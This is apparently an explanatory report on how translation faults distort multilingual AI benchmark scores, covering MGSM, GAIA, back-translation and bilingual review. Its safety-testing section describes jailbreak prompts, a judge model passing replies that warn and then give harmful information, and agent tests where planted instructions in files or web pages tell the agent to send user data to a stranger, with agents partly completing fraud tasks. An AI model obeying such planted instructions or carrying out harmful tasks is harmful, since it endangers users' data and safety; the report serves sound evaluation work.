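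When a model chooses a reading that conflicts with the key, it is at fault only if the text doesn't support that reading. In the quilt problem, a model that counts 12 years of vacations instead of 11 is not at fault. Another MGSM problem asks how long it takes to prepare 60 potatoes, at a minute and a half each for peeling and five seconds each for cutting. The question doesn't specify a unit, so a model is not at fault for answering either 5,700 seconds or 95 minutes.

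A question can be misleading without being ambiguous, however. In a problem about a party, the host needs 0.75 gift bags "per invited guest", because a quarter of the guests won't come. She invites 16 friends, and each bag costs $2. The cost is

16 × 0.75 × 2 = $24.

Many models accounted for the missing guests twice by multiplying 0.75 by the 12 friends who would turn up, and so answered $18. Peter and colleagues consider the question correct but misleading. The mistake is easy to make, but the text rules out that calculation, so the error is the model's.

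The case of the agent that deleted two contacts is much harder. The Mandarin translation of "my contact" was faithful but didn't specify how many contacts to delete. Caciolai and colleagues class this as a translation fault, but by the source test the fault is the model's, because the agent asked before deleting when the task was in English. They don't report the other two tests, which would be to give the task to Mandarin speakers and to add a word for "one" to the translation.

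Whether to blame the agent depends on what the score is for. If it is meant to measure how well the agent understands Mandarin, the comparison is unfair, because the Mandarin instruction contains less information than the English one. If it is meant to measure how well the agent serves Mandarin speakers, the failure matters, because they may well say "my contact" this way, and an agent that can't tell whether they mean one person or several should ask. But an agent that simply took the phrase as plural would not have noticed any ambiguity to ask about.

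The reader and repair tests give opposite results when a translation is awkward but understandable. In a German example from Kim and colleagues, the translation calls the solutions to mathematical problems *Antworten* (answers) instead of *Lösungen*, and addresses the AI with the formal *Sie*. Any German speaker would understand it. If a model failed because of such wording, most people would say the model's German was weak, even though a better translator could have prevented the failure.

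This doesn't seem to happen very often. *MAPS* (2025), the source of the translations that Kim and colleagues corrected, compares human ratings of the translations with agents' success on the same task in different languages. Success depended on answerability, or whether the translation keeps enough information to solve the task. Ratings of fluency, formatting and faithfulness to the original meaning did not meaningfully predict success.

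Kim and colleagues checked how often Gemini 3.1 Pro's result changed, in either direction, after they corrected a task. It changed on 67.9% of the tasks where reviewers had flagged a mismatch between question and answer key, and on 40.6% of those flagged for fluency. The lower figure may be this high partly because many tasks had several problems at once, and because an agent's result can change between runs without any correction.

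### Whether every failure has one cause

Studies that sort failures usually give each one a single label, so that the shares add up to 100%. The argument is that a reply fails because it differs from the key, and if the translation, the key and the scorer are all sound, only the model can explain the difference. If one of them is faulty, nobody can expect the model to make up for it, so that fault is the cause. On this view, every failure has one cause, which a careful enough reviewer could find.

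Finding a fault in a translation shows that it could have caused the failure, but the model might have failed anyway. In that case the failure is overdetermined, meaning that it has two causes and either would have been enough. Caciolai and colleagues found that, of the tasks Claude failed in both English and translation, 9.9% had a translation defect serious enough to change the correct action. They argue that these defects can't affect the score gap because Claude fails the English version too. That is true of the current scores, but repairing the translations might have turned a few of these failures into passes and narrowed the gap, since Claude passed the translations of some tasks that it never passed in English.

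Gemma's Bengali scores suggest overdetermination on a larger scale. Peter and colleagues tested all four combinations of old and new questions with old and new scorers:

| | Old scorer | New scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Old questions | 45.2% | 86.4% |
| New questions | 44.0% | 91.2% |

If the two corrections worked independently, their separate effects would add up to the total. The new scorer alone gained 41.2 points and the new questions alone lost 1.2, which makes 40.0. Together they gained 46.0. The difference is the interaction between them:

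91.2 − 86.4 − 44.0 + 45.2 = 6.0 points, or 15 items.

A likely explanation is that some items failed for two reasons, because the question was faulty and the model replied in Bengali digits. Correcting either one alone wouldn't have earned the point. (The 15 is a net figure from one reply per question, so the true number could be somewhat different.)

The effect of the faulty questions on Gemma's score therefore depends on the order of the corrections. Correcting the questions lowers the score by 1.2 points if the team does it before correcting the scorer, and raises it by 4.8 points if the team does it afterward. Averaging the two orders attributes 1.8 points to the questions and 44.2 to the scorer, which add up to 46.0, but this is only a convention for dividing the total.

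Other failures have two causes, and removing either one would prevent the failure. Claude Opus 4.7 failed 88 agent tasks in Mandarin, Hindi and Japanese for reasons to do with writing systems. In 53 of these, the simulated phone's data was inconsistent. For example, a name might be in Chinese characters in one place and Latin letters in another. The agent typically searched for one form and gave up, often after noticing both. Consistent data would have prevented the failure, so by the repair test the data is entirely to blame. But a more careful agent would have searched for the other form and passed without any repair. If each cause were fully blamed for every failure that removing it would prevent, the shares would add up to more than 100%.

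Researchers can give each failure one label if they decide in advance the order in which to check possible causes. Caciolai and colleagues check for a crash first, then a translation defect, then a scoring fault and finally an error by the agent, and they use the first label that fits. A translation defect that leads the agent into a mistake counts as a translation error. The labels are consistent only if reviewers agree on what counts as a defect. When the Spanish word for "title" misled the agent, the team blamed the translation, although the agent coped with the same error in Indonesian. They blamed the agent's lack of care when the phone's data mixed two scripts and it searched in only one.

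## Translation faults that raise scores or hide unsafe behaviour

The estimate of what five faulty items cost a model assumed that a fault can only turn a pass into a fail. Some faults make an item easier than the original, so that a model passes where it would otherwise have failed. If *f* of a test's *N* items give away their answers in translation, and the model would solve a sound version of each with probability *p*, its score rises on average by

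*f* × (1 − *p*) / *N*.

Items that leak the answer raise a weak model's score most and a strong model's hardly at all, while unanswerable items lower a strong model's score most. Both faults therefore make models look more alike in the target language than they are. They can also offset each other. If *p*, the model's chance of answering a sound item correctly, is one half, five leaked answers and five unanswerable items cancel exactly, and the ten bad items can't be detected from the score.

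### Answers that the translation gives away

A language model used as a translator sometimes answers a question instead of translating it. In one German item from the machine-translated version of GAIA, the translating model wrote Italian instead of German and included the answer, "Honolulu, Quincy". Kim and colleagues began their review with a script that, among other checks, searched each question for the text of its answer key. This easily catches a word-for-word leak, but it could miss an answer written in another writing system or with a different grammatical ending.

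A translation can also make an item easier without revealing the answer. Another GAIA item is a riddle written backwards. The Korean draft put the sentence in normal order and reversed only the clue word, which it kept in English as "tfel" ("left" reversed). The Korean reader no longer had to decipher the sentence, so the reviewers reversed the whole sentence and translated the clue.

In GAIA as a whole, translation faults lowered scores far more than they raised them. After Kim and colleagues corrected the items, all three models they tested scored higher in all five languages, by 10.9 to 32.7 points. These are net changes, so some leaks may have raised the uncorrected scores.

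The target language's grammar can reveal the answer to a test question even when the translation is correct. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big," the English "it" could grammatically refer to either object, and the reader needs knowledge of the world to tell which. In French, *trophée* is masculine and *valise* is feminine, so *il est trop grand* has to mean the trophy. In German, *Pokal* and *Koffer* are both masculine, so the pronoun remains ambiguous. The French example is the reverse of the Bengali tomato problem, where the target language had fewer distinctions than English.

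In a language with two equally common genders, two nouns picked at random differ in gender about half the time. A model that knew the grammar but lacked the knowledge being tested could answer the puzzles where the nouns differ in gender and guess the rest, scoring about 75%, compared with 50% for guessing in English. A translator can prevent this by choosing nouns of the same gender, but only after noticing the problem.

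### Early evidence on English wording

A less visible possibility, mentioned earlier, is that translationese itself helps, because wording close to English may be easier for models.

*Translation Artifacts in Cross-lingual Transfer Learning* (Artetxe, Labaka and Agirre, 2020), the best-known early study of translated wording, found an effect in the opposite direction. It examined XNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another. Models of that period relied on a shortcut. If the two sentences shared many words, they tended to answer that the second followed from the first. Professional translators had translated the two sentences separately, so a word that appeared in both English sentences could become two different words in the target language, causing the shortcut to fail. XLM-R, trained on English examples, answered "follows" for 32.4% of the English items but only 27.0% of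 the translated ones, although the correct share was a third in both.

To test this explanation, the team machine-translated the English training examples into Finnish and back, so that they lost shared words in the same way. XLM-R's average accuracy across 15 languages rose from 81.0% to 83.2%. The team also had native speakers write 2,490 new items in Spanish. The retrained model did no better than before on these items (80.8% against 81.0%), but it improved from 77.5% to 78.8% on a professional English translation of them. Part of the loss therefore came from translated text rather than the change of language, and Artetxe and colleagues concluded that XNLI had exaggerated the gap between English and other languages.

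They also acknowledged another interpretation, that the English scores were inflated because counting shared words is not reasoning, and that translation removed some of this inflation. *Comparable Corpora* (2025) still cites the loss of shared words as a reason for caution with translated tests. However, the finding doesn't carry over directly to current models, because they usually answer from instructions and have not been trained on one test's English examples.

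Choenni, Rajaee and colleagues (2024), in *On the Evaluation Practices in Multilingual NLP*, used Meta's translation model NLLB to translate four tests, including XNLI and XCOPA, into as many as 198 languages. Where human translations also existed, the differences in scores were negligible, and the team called machine translation a reliable alternative. They warned that existing tests overestimate models' ability in languages with little digital text by up to 7%, which they attributed to the choice of languages rather than faulty translation.

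A year later, the same four researchers were more cautious, concluding in *An Empirical Analysis of Machine Translation for Expanding Multilingual Benchmarks* (Rajaee, Choenni and colleagues, 2025) that machine translation was "not yet a fully reliable method" for evaluating multilingual models. The 25-model experiment described earlier also found a more than negligible difference, with models scoring higher on a language model's translations than on human ones. Even equal scores on human and machine translations can't rule out that English wording helps the models, because both versions come from the same English text.

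### An audit of English cues in Chinese tests

In *The Translation Tax Is Not a Scalar*, Lin, Liu and Li (2026) tried to measure the "translation tax", their term for the part of a translated score that comes from leftover English cues rather than from changed meaning. Nobody can observe it directly, because that would require the same items written naturally in Chinese, so they used four indirect methods.

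For the first, they drew 228 items from the Chinese part of MMMLU, four from each of its 57 subjects, and 100 from the Chinese part of Belebele. A DeepSeek model translated the Chinese back into English. The team compared each back-translation with the original English using BLEU, a measure from 0 to 1 of how many short word sequences two texts share. They dropped every item that scored below 0.30, since its meaning might have changed. This left 213 MMMLU items and 87 from Belebele. Two of the rejected history items had entirely different questions in the Chinese and English files.

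Three OpenAI models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and GPT-5.4 mini) then answered both English versions. Across both tests and all three models, scores averaged 2.2 points higher on the original than on the back-translation, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.1 to 4.4. This result depends heavily on GPT-5.4 mini, which often returned no readable answer. Without that model, the average difference is 1.5 points and the interval includes zero.

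Even if the 2.2-point difference were reliable, it would be hard to interpret. Lin and colleagues point out that errors in the back-translation also lower the second score, so the measure mixes lost cues with new mistakes. A more basic problem is that the measure detects cues lost in the round trip, when the question was which cues the Chinese kept. A cue that survived translation into Chinese could easily survive translation back into English, and it would then produce no difference in score.

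The second method compared translated MMMLU with 545 questions from the Chinese part of INCLUDE, which come from local exams. If English cues inflate translated scores, models should do better on MMMLU. The three OpenAI models did, but by only 0.2 to 2.9 points, and each interval included zero. Two of the three Chinese models did much worse on MMMLU, DeepSeek by 7.8 points and Qwen-Max by 12.5. They may be better at natural Chinese or more familiar with the content of Chinese exams. The two tests have different questions, so the comparison can't separate these explanations.

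A third method, in which a language model rated how visible the English cues were in each item, produced nothing usable. It covered only 30 items, and the original and back-translated scores differed on just one of the items with complete ratings.

The fourth method is the most informative because it changed the wording but kept the question the same. DeepSeek rewrote 119 of the Chinese MMMLU items in more natural Chinese. If leftover English phrasing had been helping the models, scores should have fallen. Instead, they rose by an average of 2.5 points across five models (interval −1.7 to 7.1). Two people checked 50 of the rewrites, and on the 46 that both accepted, the rise was 0.9 points. In an earlier run, a formatting bug that printed the option letters twice had made the effect seem to differ between OpenAI's models and the Chinese ones.

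Lin and colleagues rely most on a contrast between two groups of items. Scores rose by 10.3 points on "high-residue" items and fell by 1.5 on "low-residue" ones, which they take as a sign that items with more leftover English are more fragile. But they had sorted the items by the models' answers, not by wording. High-residue items were those that all three OpenAI models had answered correctly in English but at least one had missed in Chinese, while low-residue items were those that all three had answered correctly in both languages. On any second attempt, scores would tend to rise in the first group and fall in the second. The audit reports no rerun of the unchanged Chinese items, which would have shown how much of the contrast came from this selection.

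The audit therefore gives little reason to think that English cues inflate Chinese scores by much. Its best-controlled comparison suggests that they lower scores, if anything, although its samples are too small to rule out an effect of a point or two in either direction. An effect of that size matters little for a weak model, but it is as large as the Yoruba gap estimated earlier for Fable 5.2.

### Safety tests in ten languages

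A mathematics item has one right answer, and a bad translation usually makes it harder to reach. A safety test might ask the model for help with a crime, and many replies are acceptable, such as a refusal, a warning or legal alternatives. If a bad translation leads the model to give an irrelevant reply, that may also be harmless, so the model might look safer than it is.

Government AI institutes and offices from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom ran the largest relevant exercise, reported in *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026). They translated over 6,000 prompts for it, using a mix of human and machine translation that native speakers checked. The prompts covered privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaking, meaning attempts to get a model to break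 its rules. Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B replied in English and nine other languages, but the report does not identify which results belong to which model. A third model judged the replies, and then human annotators did.

Based on the human verdicts, which took precedence, one model gave acceptable replies 85.1% of the time on average and the other 73.7%. Scores were generally slightly lower in other languages than in English. Privacy was an exception, with English scoring about 8 points below the best other language for one model and about 14 points below for the other.

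The judging model often missed unsafe behaviour. Its verdicts differed from people's on 18.9% of the Japanese replies and 15.0% of the Telugu ones, most commonly because a reply opened with a warning and then gave the harmful information. On one set of Japanese prompts, people found 111 replies from the two models unacceptable, and the judge passed 59 of them. It did not reject any reply in that set that people found acceptable. The Japanese team noted that annotators could see the judge's verdicts as they worked, so the true disagreement may be larger.

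Annotators also recorded problems with the translations:

- In Malay, a request to "forge" handwriting became a request to copy it (*menyalin*), which sounds innocent.
- The Cantonese drafts needed heavy correction because the translation program kept drifting into Mandarin. The models also failed to recognise some names in Cantonese spelling and gave irrelevant replies.
- Some Telugu prompts came from Japanese by way of English, so an error in the first translation would carry over into the second.
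- The Farsi prompts were formal, although Farsi speakers may well write to a chatbot informally.

One prompt no longer tested what it was meant to, even though it had no translation error. It was meant to test whether models would respect the copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but the Cantonese annotators were working under Canadian law, and the copyright had expired in Canada.

### Harmless replies to misunderstood requests

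A garbled translation could make a model look safe by obscuring the harmful request. The model would give a harmless reply because the prompt no longer conveys what the user wants, and the scorer would count that reply as safe.

The exercise provides good evidence for the last two steps. The Telugu annotator noted that many replies were labelled "harmless" because they were unrelated to the prompt, and that others were so hard to read that they could pass as safe. The French team found replies that were acceptable only because the model had misunderstood the instruction. In another Telugu case, a model garbled the names of a pupil and a school into "Atmakur Kuvata Bank High School", then refused because it had no access to private information about individuals. That counts as a proper refusal, although the model had misread whom the question was about.

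In these cases, however, the annotators mostly blamed the model. They thought it had probably mistranslated a usable prompt internally, which makes the failure the model's own under the reader test. The Malay "forge" example does have a translation fault, but Vij and colleagues say only that the softer word affected the response. It could just as well have made the model look less safe, since a model that would refuse to forge handwriting may help someone copy it. In another Malay prompt, the translation changed "Hello", which should have stayed in English, to "Helo". This led the model to misunderstand the task and refuse to translate the word into Spanish. The report doesn't say how that refusal was scored, or whether a sound translation would have drawn a harmful reply, so it has no case in which a translation fault clearly made a model look safer than it was.

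The formula for leaked answers gives a rough limit on the effect, which is largest where the safeguards are weakest. Suppose 10% of the prompts are so garbled that every reply to them is harmless. A model that handles 85.1% of sound prompts acceptably would gain about 1.5 points, and one that handles 73.7% would gain 2.6. On jailbreaking prompts in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one model replied acceptably only about half the time, so the gain there would be about 5 points.

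It did not reverse the general pattern in this exercise. In the comparison between Korean and English, for example, 98 attacks worked only in Korean and 29 only in English. But a shift of a few points could hide part of a real difference, and the scoring rules allowed this. The exercise defined an acceptable reply as both relevant and safe, yet annotators passed irrelevant ones. The institutes added a "not applicable" label during the exercise and recommended separate labels for off-topic and meaningless replies in future.

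### Agents that fail to carry out the harm

The institutes' next exercise tested agents, and its rules for handling confusion vary by task. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on about 1,200 translated tasks involving fraud or leaks of sensitive information, 156 in each of eight languages, and about 1,000 translated tools. Some harmless tasks led the agent to a file or web page containing a planted instruction, such as one to send the user's data to a stranger.

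| Task | What counts as a pass | Likely effect of confusion on the score |
|---|---|---|
| The user asks for something harmful | Only an outright refusal | Lowers it, because a half-finished attempt fails |
| A harmless task with a planted instruction | Refusing or ignoring the instruction | Can raise it, because an agent may ignore what it doesn't understand |
| A harmless task that needs care | Completing it safely or asking for clarification | Lowers it |

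Translation errors broke some runs. In some cases, a translator changed a name in the task but not in the tool that had to look it up, so the tool failed. Seah and colleagues say this made the safety results less reliable. The same error could make an agent look safer or less safe, depending on the row of the table.

The Farsi results fit the middle row. Both agents passed less often in Farsi than in English overall. But on sensitive information the weaker agent passed 8 points more often in Farsi, and planted instructions worked less well on both agents. The Canadian team who annotated Farsi attributed this to the agents' weaker ability to follow injected Farsi instructions, not to greater caution. Tool calls failed more often in Farsi, and agents that finished a harmful task in English often completed only part of it in Farsi. The team expect the agents to become less safe in Farsi as their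 Farsi improves.

In Telugu, the same weakness lowered the agents' scores. On fraud tasks, the stronger agent carried out part of the harmful activity in 36% of cases, compared with 14% in English, and each of these cases was scored as a fail.

Poor language skills can't explain every such result. On sensitive-information tasks with a planted instruction, the stronger agent passed 92% in French and 84% in English, and the French annotators found its French comprehensible on every task. But the difference is only two tasks out of 25, in a single run.

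## Back-translation

Back-translation lets a team check test items in a language that nobody on the team reads, such as Telugu or Farsi. A second translator translates the items back into English, and the team compares the result with the original. The method comes from cross-cultural psychology, and some benchmark makers now run it automatically on thousands of items.

### The original procedure

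The psychologist Richard Brislin did not invent back-translation, but his work made it famous. Brislin (1970), in *Back-Translation for Cross-Cultural Research*, had 94 bilingual students at the University of Guam translate short English essays into ten languages, or translate them back. The procedure he recommended runs roughly as follows:

1. Write English that is easy to translate, with simple sentences, no metaphors, and repeated nouns instead of pronouns.
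2. Have one bilingual person translate it.
3. Have another, who has not seen the original, translate the result back into English.
4. Ask several raters to compare the versions and list any differences in meaning.
5. Correct the errors and repeat steps 2 to 4 until the raters find none. If a phrase will not translate, change the English too.
6. Try the translation on speakers of the target language, and ask a bilingual person to criticise it.
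7. Give bilingual people the original, the translation or a mixture of the two, and check that their answers are similar.

A benchmark maker can't change the English so freely, because scores on the new English version are no longer comparable with published ones.

The full procedure is slow. Brislin used it to translate a 33-item questionnaire into Chamorro, a language of Guam, which took six translators, three rounds and more than 200 hours of work. Trying the questionnaire on ten Chamorro speakers still exposed problems that the comparison of English versions had missed. At Brislin's rate of about six hours per item, MGSM's 250 problems would take about 1,500 hours per language.

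Brislin gave three reasons why a perfect back-translation might come from a poor translation. Both translators may follow the same convention for a pair of words that don't quite match, such as "friend" and the Spanish *amigo*. The second translator may make sense of a bad text and write good English anyway. The first translator may keep so much English grammar that the text is easy to translate back but hard for anyone else to read.

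His results justified the caution. Two raters who compared the same essays with their back-translations mostly agreed on which had many errors, but only 51% to 64% of the specific errors they found were the same. The number of errors in a back-translation had a correlation of 0.58 with the number that bilingual raters found in the translation itself, so one count explained only about a third (0.58²) of the variation in the other. One set of Palauan essays had the fewest errors by the bilingual raters' count but a very poor back-translation.

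### Automatic acceptance rules

Benchmark makers now use programs in place of most of the people involved in back-translation. Their procedures differ mainly in the test for whether a translation is good enough.

The simplest rule is a similarity threshold. In *Surfacing Subtle Stereotypes*, Saeed, Abdul-Mageed and Shehata (2025) used GPT-4o to translate 1,200 English debate prompts into six languages and to translate a random sample back. They compared each back-translation with its original using a sentence encoder, which turns a text into a list of numbers representing its meaning. Two texts score 1 if their lists, treated as vectors, point in the same direction. The median score for every language was above their threshold of 0.90, ranging from 0.917 in Swahili to 0.995 in Nigerian Pidgin.

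Many prompts can score below the threshold even when the median is above it. The middle half of the Swahili scores spans 0.047. If that range is centred on the median, more than a quarter of the sampled Swahili prompts scored under 0.90. Saeed and colleagues attribute the Pidgin figure to the language's closeness to English, but a prompt that GPT-4o had left entirely in English would have scored even higher.

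A second rule is to have a model judge whether the two English texts mean the same. *Knowledge Beyond Language* (Hwang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model has forgotten private facts, using 3,800 questions and answers about invented people in nine languages besides English. Google Translate produced each translation and its back-translation, and a Qwen3 model compared the back-translation with the original. If the meaning differed, ChatGPT revised the translation and the cycle began again. The cycle ended only when a human annotator confirmed that the back-translation matched the original English, a check that doesn't require knowing the other language.

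*XIFBench* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) checks translations one requirement at a time. It breaks 558 instructions into 1,664 yes-or-no requirements, such as whether each section of the reply keeps to two sentences. After translating the instructions into five languages, the team used GPT-4o and Google's back-translations to check that each requirement had survived. Only 0.29% had not, which is about five requirements, or 24 if the team counted each one separately in every language.

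This rule suits test items better than a single score for the whole text, because a lost "not" or a changed number would alter a particular requirement. The error rate may be low partly because Li and colleagues had already removed ambiguous instructions and those that depend on features of English, such as capital letters. The judge scores replies in all languages against the English requirements, so if the check missed a translation error, a model could lose a point for ignoring a condition that its instructions never contained.

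All three teams used the same system in both directions, so Brislin's second, independent translator has disappeared. A system that habitually pairs the wrong two words may reverse its own mistake on the way back. A language model may not be a blind translator either. GSM8K and MMLU are widely available online, and a model that met their questions in training could restore the original wording from memory. (This can't have happened with Hwang and colleagues' invented people.)

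Revising a translation until its back-translation passes also favours literal wording. Dept (2020), in *Why back translation is inadequate to assess quality in a translated test*, warns that overly literal translations do well in back-translation but may not work as test questions. Dept co-founded the translation company cApStAn, which has a commercial interest in more elaborate methods, but Brislin had already made a similar point about English grammar.

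### One word in fifty

The German version of the flower-seller problem in MGSM rounds prices up instead of to the nearest dollar. A faithful back-translation would contain the word "up", which an attentive reader would notice but a similarity threshold might not catch.

The effect is easy to calculate for the simplest kind of similarity, which counts words and ignores their meaning. If neither text repeats a word, the score is

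shared words / √(words in the first text × words in the second).

"He rounds each price to the nearest dollar" has eight words. Adding "up" makes nine, so the score is 8/√72, or 0.94. If the sentence belongs to a problem with 50 different words, the score for the whole problem is 50/√(50 × 51), or 0.99. Dropping a "not" from a problem of that length also gives 0.99.

A harmless paraphrase, "He rounds every amount to the closest dollar", scores much lower, at 5/8 or 0.63, because it shares five of its eight words with the original. A threshold of 0.90 would therefore accept the sentence that changes the answer and reject the harmless paraphrase.

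Sentence encoders do better than this because they can recognise that "nearest" and "closest" mean the same. But they represent the whole text at once, and most of a word problem stays the same when one condition changes. Saeed and colleagues found that different English prompts on the same broad subject already had an average similarity of 0.69 to 0.74. On that scale, two versions of a problem that differ by one word would probably score well above 0.90. A small change of wording can be harmless in their prompts, which set up a debate on a given topic, but it often isn't in an arithmetic problem.

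For mathematics items, a judging model or a human reader is a better choice than a threshold, because either can be told to look for changed conditions. But neither can find a translation error that does not appear in the back-translated English.

### Faults that vanish on the way back

Whether a fault remains visible in the back-translation depends partly on English vocabulary and grammar. The table gives likely back-translations of some of the faulty items described earlier. They are not results from an experiment.

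| Translation | Likely back-translation | Is the fault visible? |
|---|---|---|
| German: the flower seller rounds prices up | "rounds up to the nearest dollar" | Yes |
| Slovenian: two different options become identical | "Not wrong, not wrong" twice | Yes |
| Spanish: *cargos* for the titles of events | "positions" | Yes |
| Indonesian: *gelar* for the titles of events | "titles" | No |
| French: *cette patiente* for a 14-year-old boy | "this patient" | No |
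| Mandarin: "my contact", which could mean several | "my contact" | No |

Back-translation would expose the mistake about titles in Spanish but hide it in Indonesian, because English uses "title" for both meanings. It would also hide the French error, because "patient" has no gender in English. Dept's *Why back translation is inadequate to assess quality in translated surveys* gives another example of a distinction lost in English, between the formal and informal words for "you".

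The Mandarin item has an ambiguity rather than an error. The back-translator has to write either "contact" or "contacts", and if they choose the singular, which is valid, the back-translation matches the original English sentence. Back-translation is especially likely to miss ambiguity because a back-translator who sees only one reading will write only that one.

Some errors disappear because the back-translator corrects them. A helpful translator might assume that the backward dates in EU20's French history question (600–1450 B.C.E.) were a slip, and write C.E. Back-translation may or may not expose the error in the German glasses problem. If the translator wrote "each additional glass", a reader would see that the discount now applies to every glass after the first. A looser translator might write "every other glass", meaning all the others, which an English reader would take to mean every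 second glass, as in the original.

The best evidence from real questionnaires comes from *Assessing the use of back translation* (Behr, 2017), which used records from the 2012 European Quality of Life Survey. When additional people repeated the comparison between the original and the back-translation, they did not consistently find the same flaws. Native speakers then checked the translation itself, which showed that back-translation had found some real problems but had also raised quite a few false alarms and missed many other problems. Behr considered the missed problems the more important failing.

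Behr and Hanke (2019), in *Assessment of Questionnaire Translations*, give a German example of each result. Back-translation exposed an error when "campaigning" by charities returned as "election campaigning", because the German had used *Wahlkampf*. It missed an error in "I have felt downhearted and depressed". The German used *depressiv*, which is closer to the clinical condition, but the word returned as "depressed". The false alarm came from a question about "a club, society or an association", which returned as the odd-looking "an association, a collective or a federation" even though the German was fine.

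False alarms waste time and can damage a good item, because a translator who receives a list of differences may make the German more literal just to get a better match.

### Giving the model all three versions

Back-translation can also help tell model errors from translation errors. If a model passes the source version of an item but fails the target version, a developer can test the model on the back-translation. If it fails that too, this suggests that the meaning changed in translation.

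The table lists every pattern that includes a wrong answer, scored against the original key.

| Source | Target | Back-translation | What the pattern suggests | Rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | The translation changed the question | The model is weak in the language, and the back-translator made a separate mistake |
| Right | Wrong | Right | The model is weak in the language | The back-translation hid a fault, or the scorer misread the reply |
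| Right | Right | Wrong | The back-translator made a mistake | The translation is faulty, but the model guessed what it was supposed to mean |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | The model can't solve the problem | The source is ambiguous, or the key is wrong |
| Wrong | Right | Right | The translator removed an ambiguity | The translation gives away the answer |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | The target language gives a clue that English can't, such as gender | Chance |
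| Wrong | Wrong | Right | The back-translator made the question clearer | Chance |

A model's answers are more informative than whether they were marked correct. A model that gives $64 for the English glasses problem, $50 for the German version and $50 for a faithful back-translation has almost certainly understood all three. Matching wrong answers mean less in a multiple-choice test, because with four options, two wrong answers chosen at random match a third of the time.

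The right, wrong, right pattern is the most likely to mislead, because it looks like a model error but could come from any hidden fault in the previous table. The old MGSM scorer, which didn't recognise Bengali digits, could also produce it.

This pattern is also the easier of the two main ones to get by chance. Suppose nothing is wrong with any version, and a model answers each correctly 90% of the time. If its mistakes are independent, it will produce right, wrong, right on

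0.9 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 8.1% of items,

or about 20 of MGSM's 250. It will produce right, wrong, wrong on only 0.9%, or about two. Running each version several times would remove most of these accidents. It would not remove the hidden faults, so a pass on the back-translation is weak evidence that the translation is sound.

Brislin tried a version of this test on people. Readers of Chamorro and Palauan answered factual questions using 20 translated essays, and two Americans answered the same questions using the back-translations. He hoped that any differences would show whether the translation or the back-translation had caused the trouble. Readers made similar numbers of mistakes on average, 1.7 per translated essay and 2.0 per back-translation. But the correlation between the two was only 0.30, too weak to distinguish from chance with so few essays. The number of meaning errors that raters found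 in a back-translation was almost uncorrelated (−0.02) with how well people understood the translation. Brislin thought the questions might have been too easy to separate good translations from bad ones. Even so, a method that gives similar averages can still be unreliable for deciding whether the model or the translation caused the error on a single item.

### The dispute among survey and test specialists

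Back-translation spread beyond psychology. *A Theoretical Framework for Back-Translation as a Quality Assessment Tool* (Tyupa, 2011) lists marketing, educational testing and nursing among the fields that use it. Many specialists in survey translation have since turned against it. Mohler, Dorer and colleagues (2016) write in *Translation*, a chapter of the Cross-Cultural Survey Guidelines, that approaches such as back-translation "do not comply with the latest translation research". The International Test Commission's guidelines for adapting tests to other languages also warn against relying on back-translation alone.

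The main objection to back-translation is that reviewers compare two English texts, the original and the back-translation, so nobody judges the translation that test-takers will read. Mohler and colleagues instead recommend team translation, in which two or more translators work independently and then discuss their versions with reviewers. They argue that this is no more expensive, because the review goes faster when the translators already know the difficult passages.

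The guidelines recommend team translation more confidently than the evidence supported. In 2019, Behr and Hanke presented a plan for an experiment comparing it with back-translation. They favoured team translation but said that the field lacked the data to show its advantages, and they expected no difference when experienced translators worked on simple questions. However, they cited a 2015 experiment by Epstein and colleagues on a health questionnaire, in which an expert committee improved the translation but back-translation did not.

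Medical researchers have been more supportive of back-translation. *Reviewing back translation reports of questionnaires* (Kulis, Whittaker et al., 2017) describes a general consensus that reviewing the back-translation is an important step in translating questionnaires for patients. In this field, back-translation comes after the forward translations have been merged and before a pilot test, so it is one of several checks. *Survey Translation and Back Translation*, a guide for field researchers from Innovations for Poverty Action, also treats it as a quality check to do before collecting data.

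The strongest argument for back-translation is practical. A coordinator responsible for 40 languages can't read most of them, and without a back-translation has to trust each translator's work. With one, the coordinator can at least ask questions. That is a good reason to make a back-translation, particularly now that a language model can produce one in seconds, but matching English isn't enough to approve an item. In the Malay safety prompt where "forge" handwriting was translated as *menyalin*, the back-translation would probably have said "copy". Someone who knew no Malay could have noticed this and asked the translator for a stronger word.

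## Review by bilingual readers

A bilingual reviewer compares the translation directly with the original, so the check doesn't depend on a second translator's rendering of it back into English. How many problems the reviewer finds depends largely on the instructions. When two teams had people review the same set of machine-translated agent tasks, the first team's reviewers gave the translations high marks, while the second team's changed more than 80% of the tasks in every language.

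### Five instructions for a reviewer

In the German MGSM problem about glasses, one mistranslated phrase changed the correct total from $64 to $50. A team could give a reviewer any of five tasks for this problem. The results in the table are guesses.

| Instruction | Likely result for the glasses problem |
|---|---|
| Rate accuracy and fluency from 1 to 5 | High marks, because the German is good and only one phrase is wrong |
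| Mark each error | The phrase, if the reviewer compares the texts closely enough |
| Say whether the question can be answered | "Yes", because it has a clear answer, $50 |
| Solve the problem from the German alone | $50, which doesn't match the key |
| Rewrite whatever is wrong | A corrected phrase, if the reviewer notices it, and perhaps some changes of style |

Solving is the only one of the five that exposes the fault even if the reviewer never notices it. It is also the slowest, and it requires a reviewer who can do the mathematics, or the law or medicine in other tests. Rewriting improves the test during the review. For Global MMLU, for example, Singh and colleagues showed reviewers the original and translated questions and answers together and asked them to edit any translation that missed the intended meaning.

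### Two translators and a reconciler

International school tests start checking before the review, by having two people translate everything. Arffman (2013), in *Problems and Issues in Translating International Educational Achievement Tests*, describes the procedure that the OECD recommends for PISA:

1. Two translators work independently, one from an English source version and the other from a French one.
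2. A third person, the reconciler, merges their work into one national version, sometimes with advice from a subject expert.
3. An outside verifier compares this version with the source and suggests corrections, some of them obligatory.
4. The national team settles the final text, and the verifier checks that it includes the obligatory corrections.

The OECD describes the same steps for PISA 2022. The verifiers were native speakers of the language of instruction and knew about education systems.

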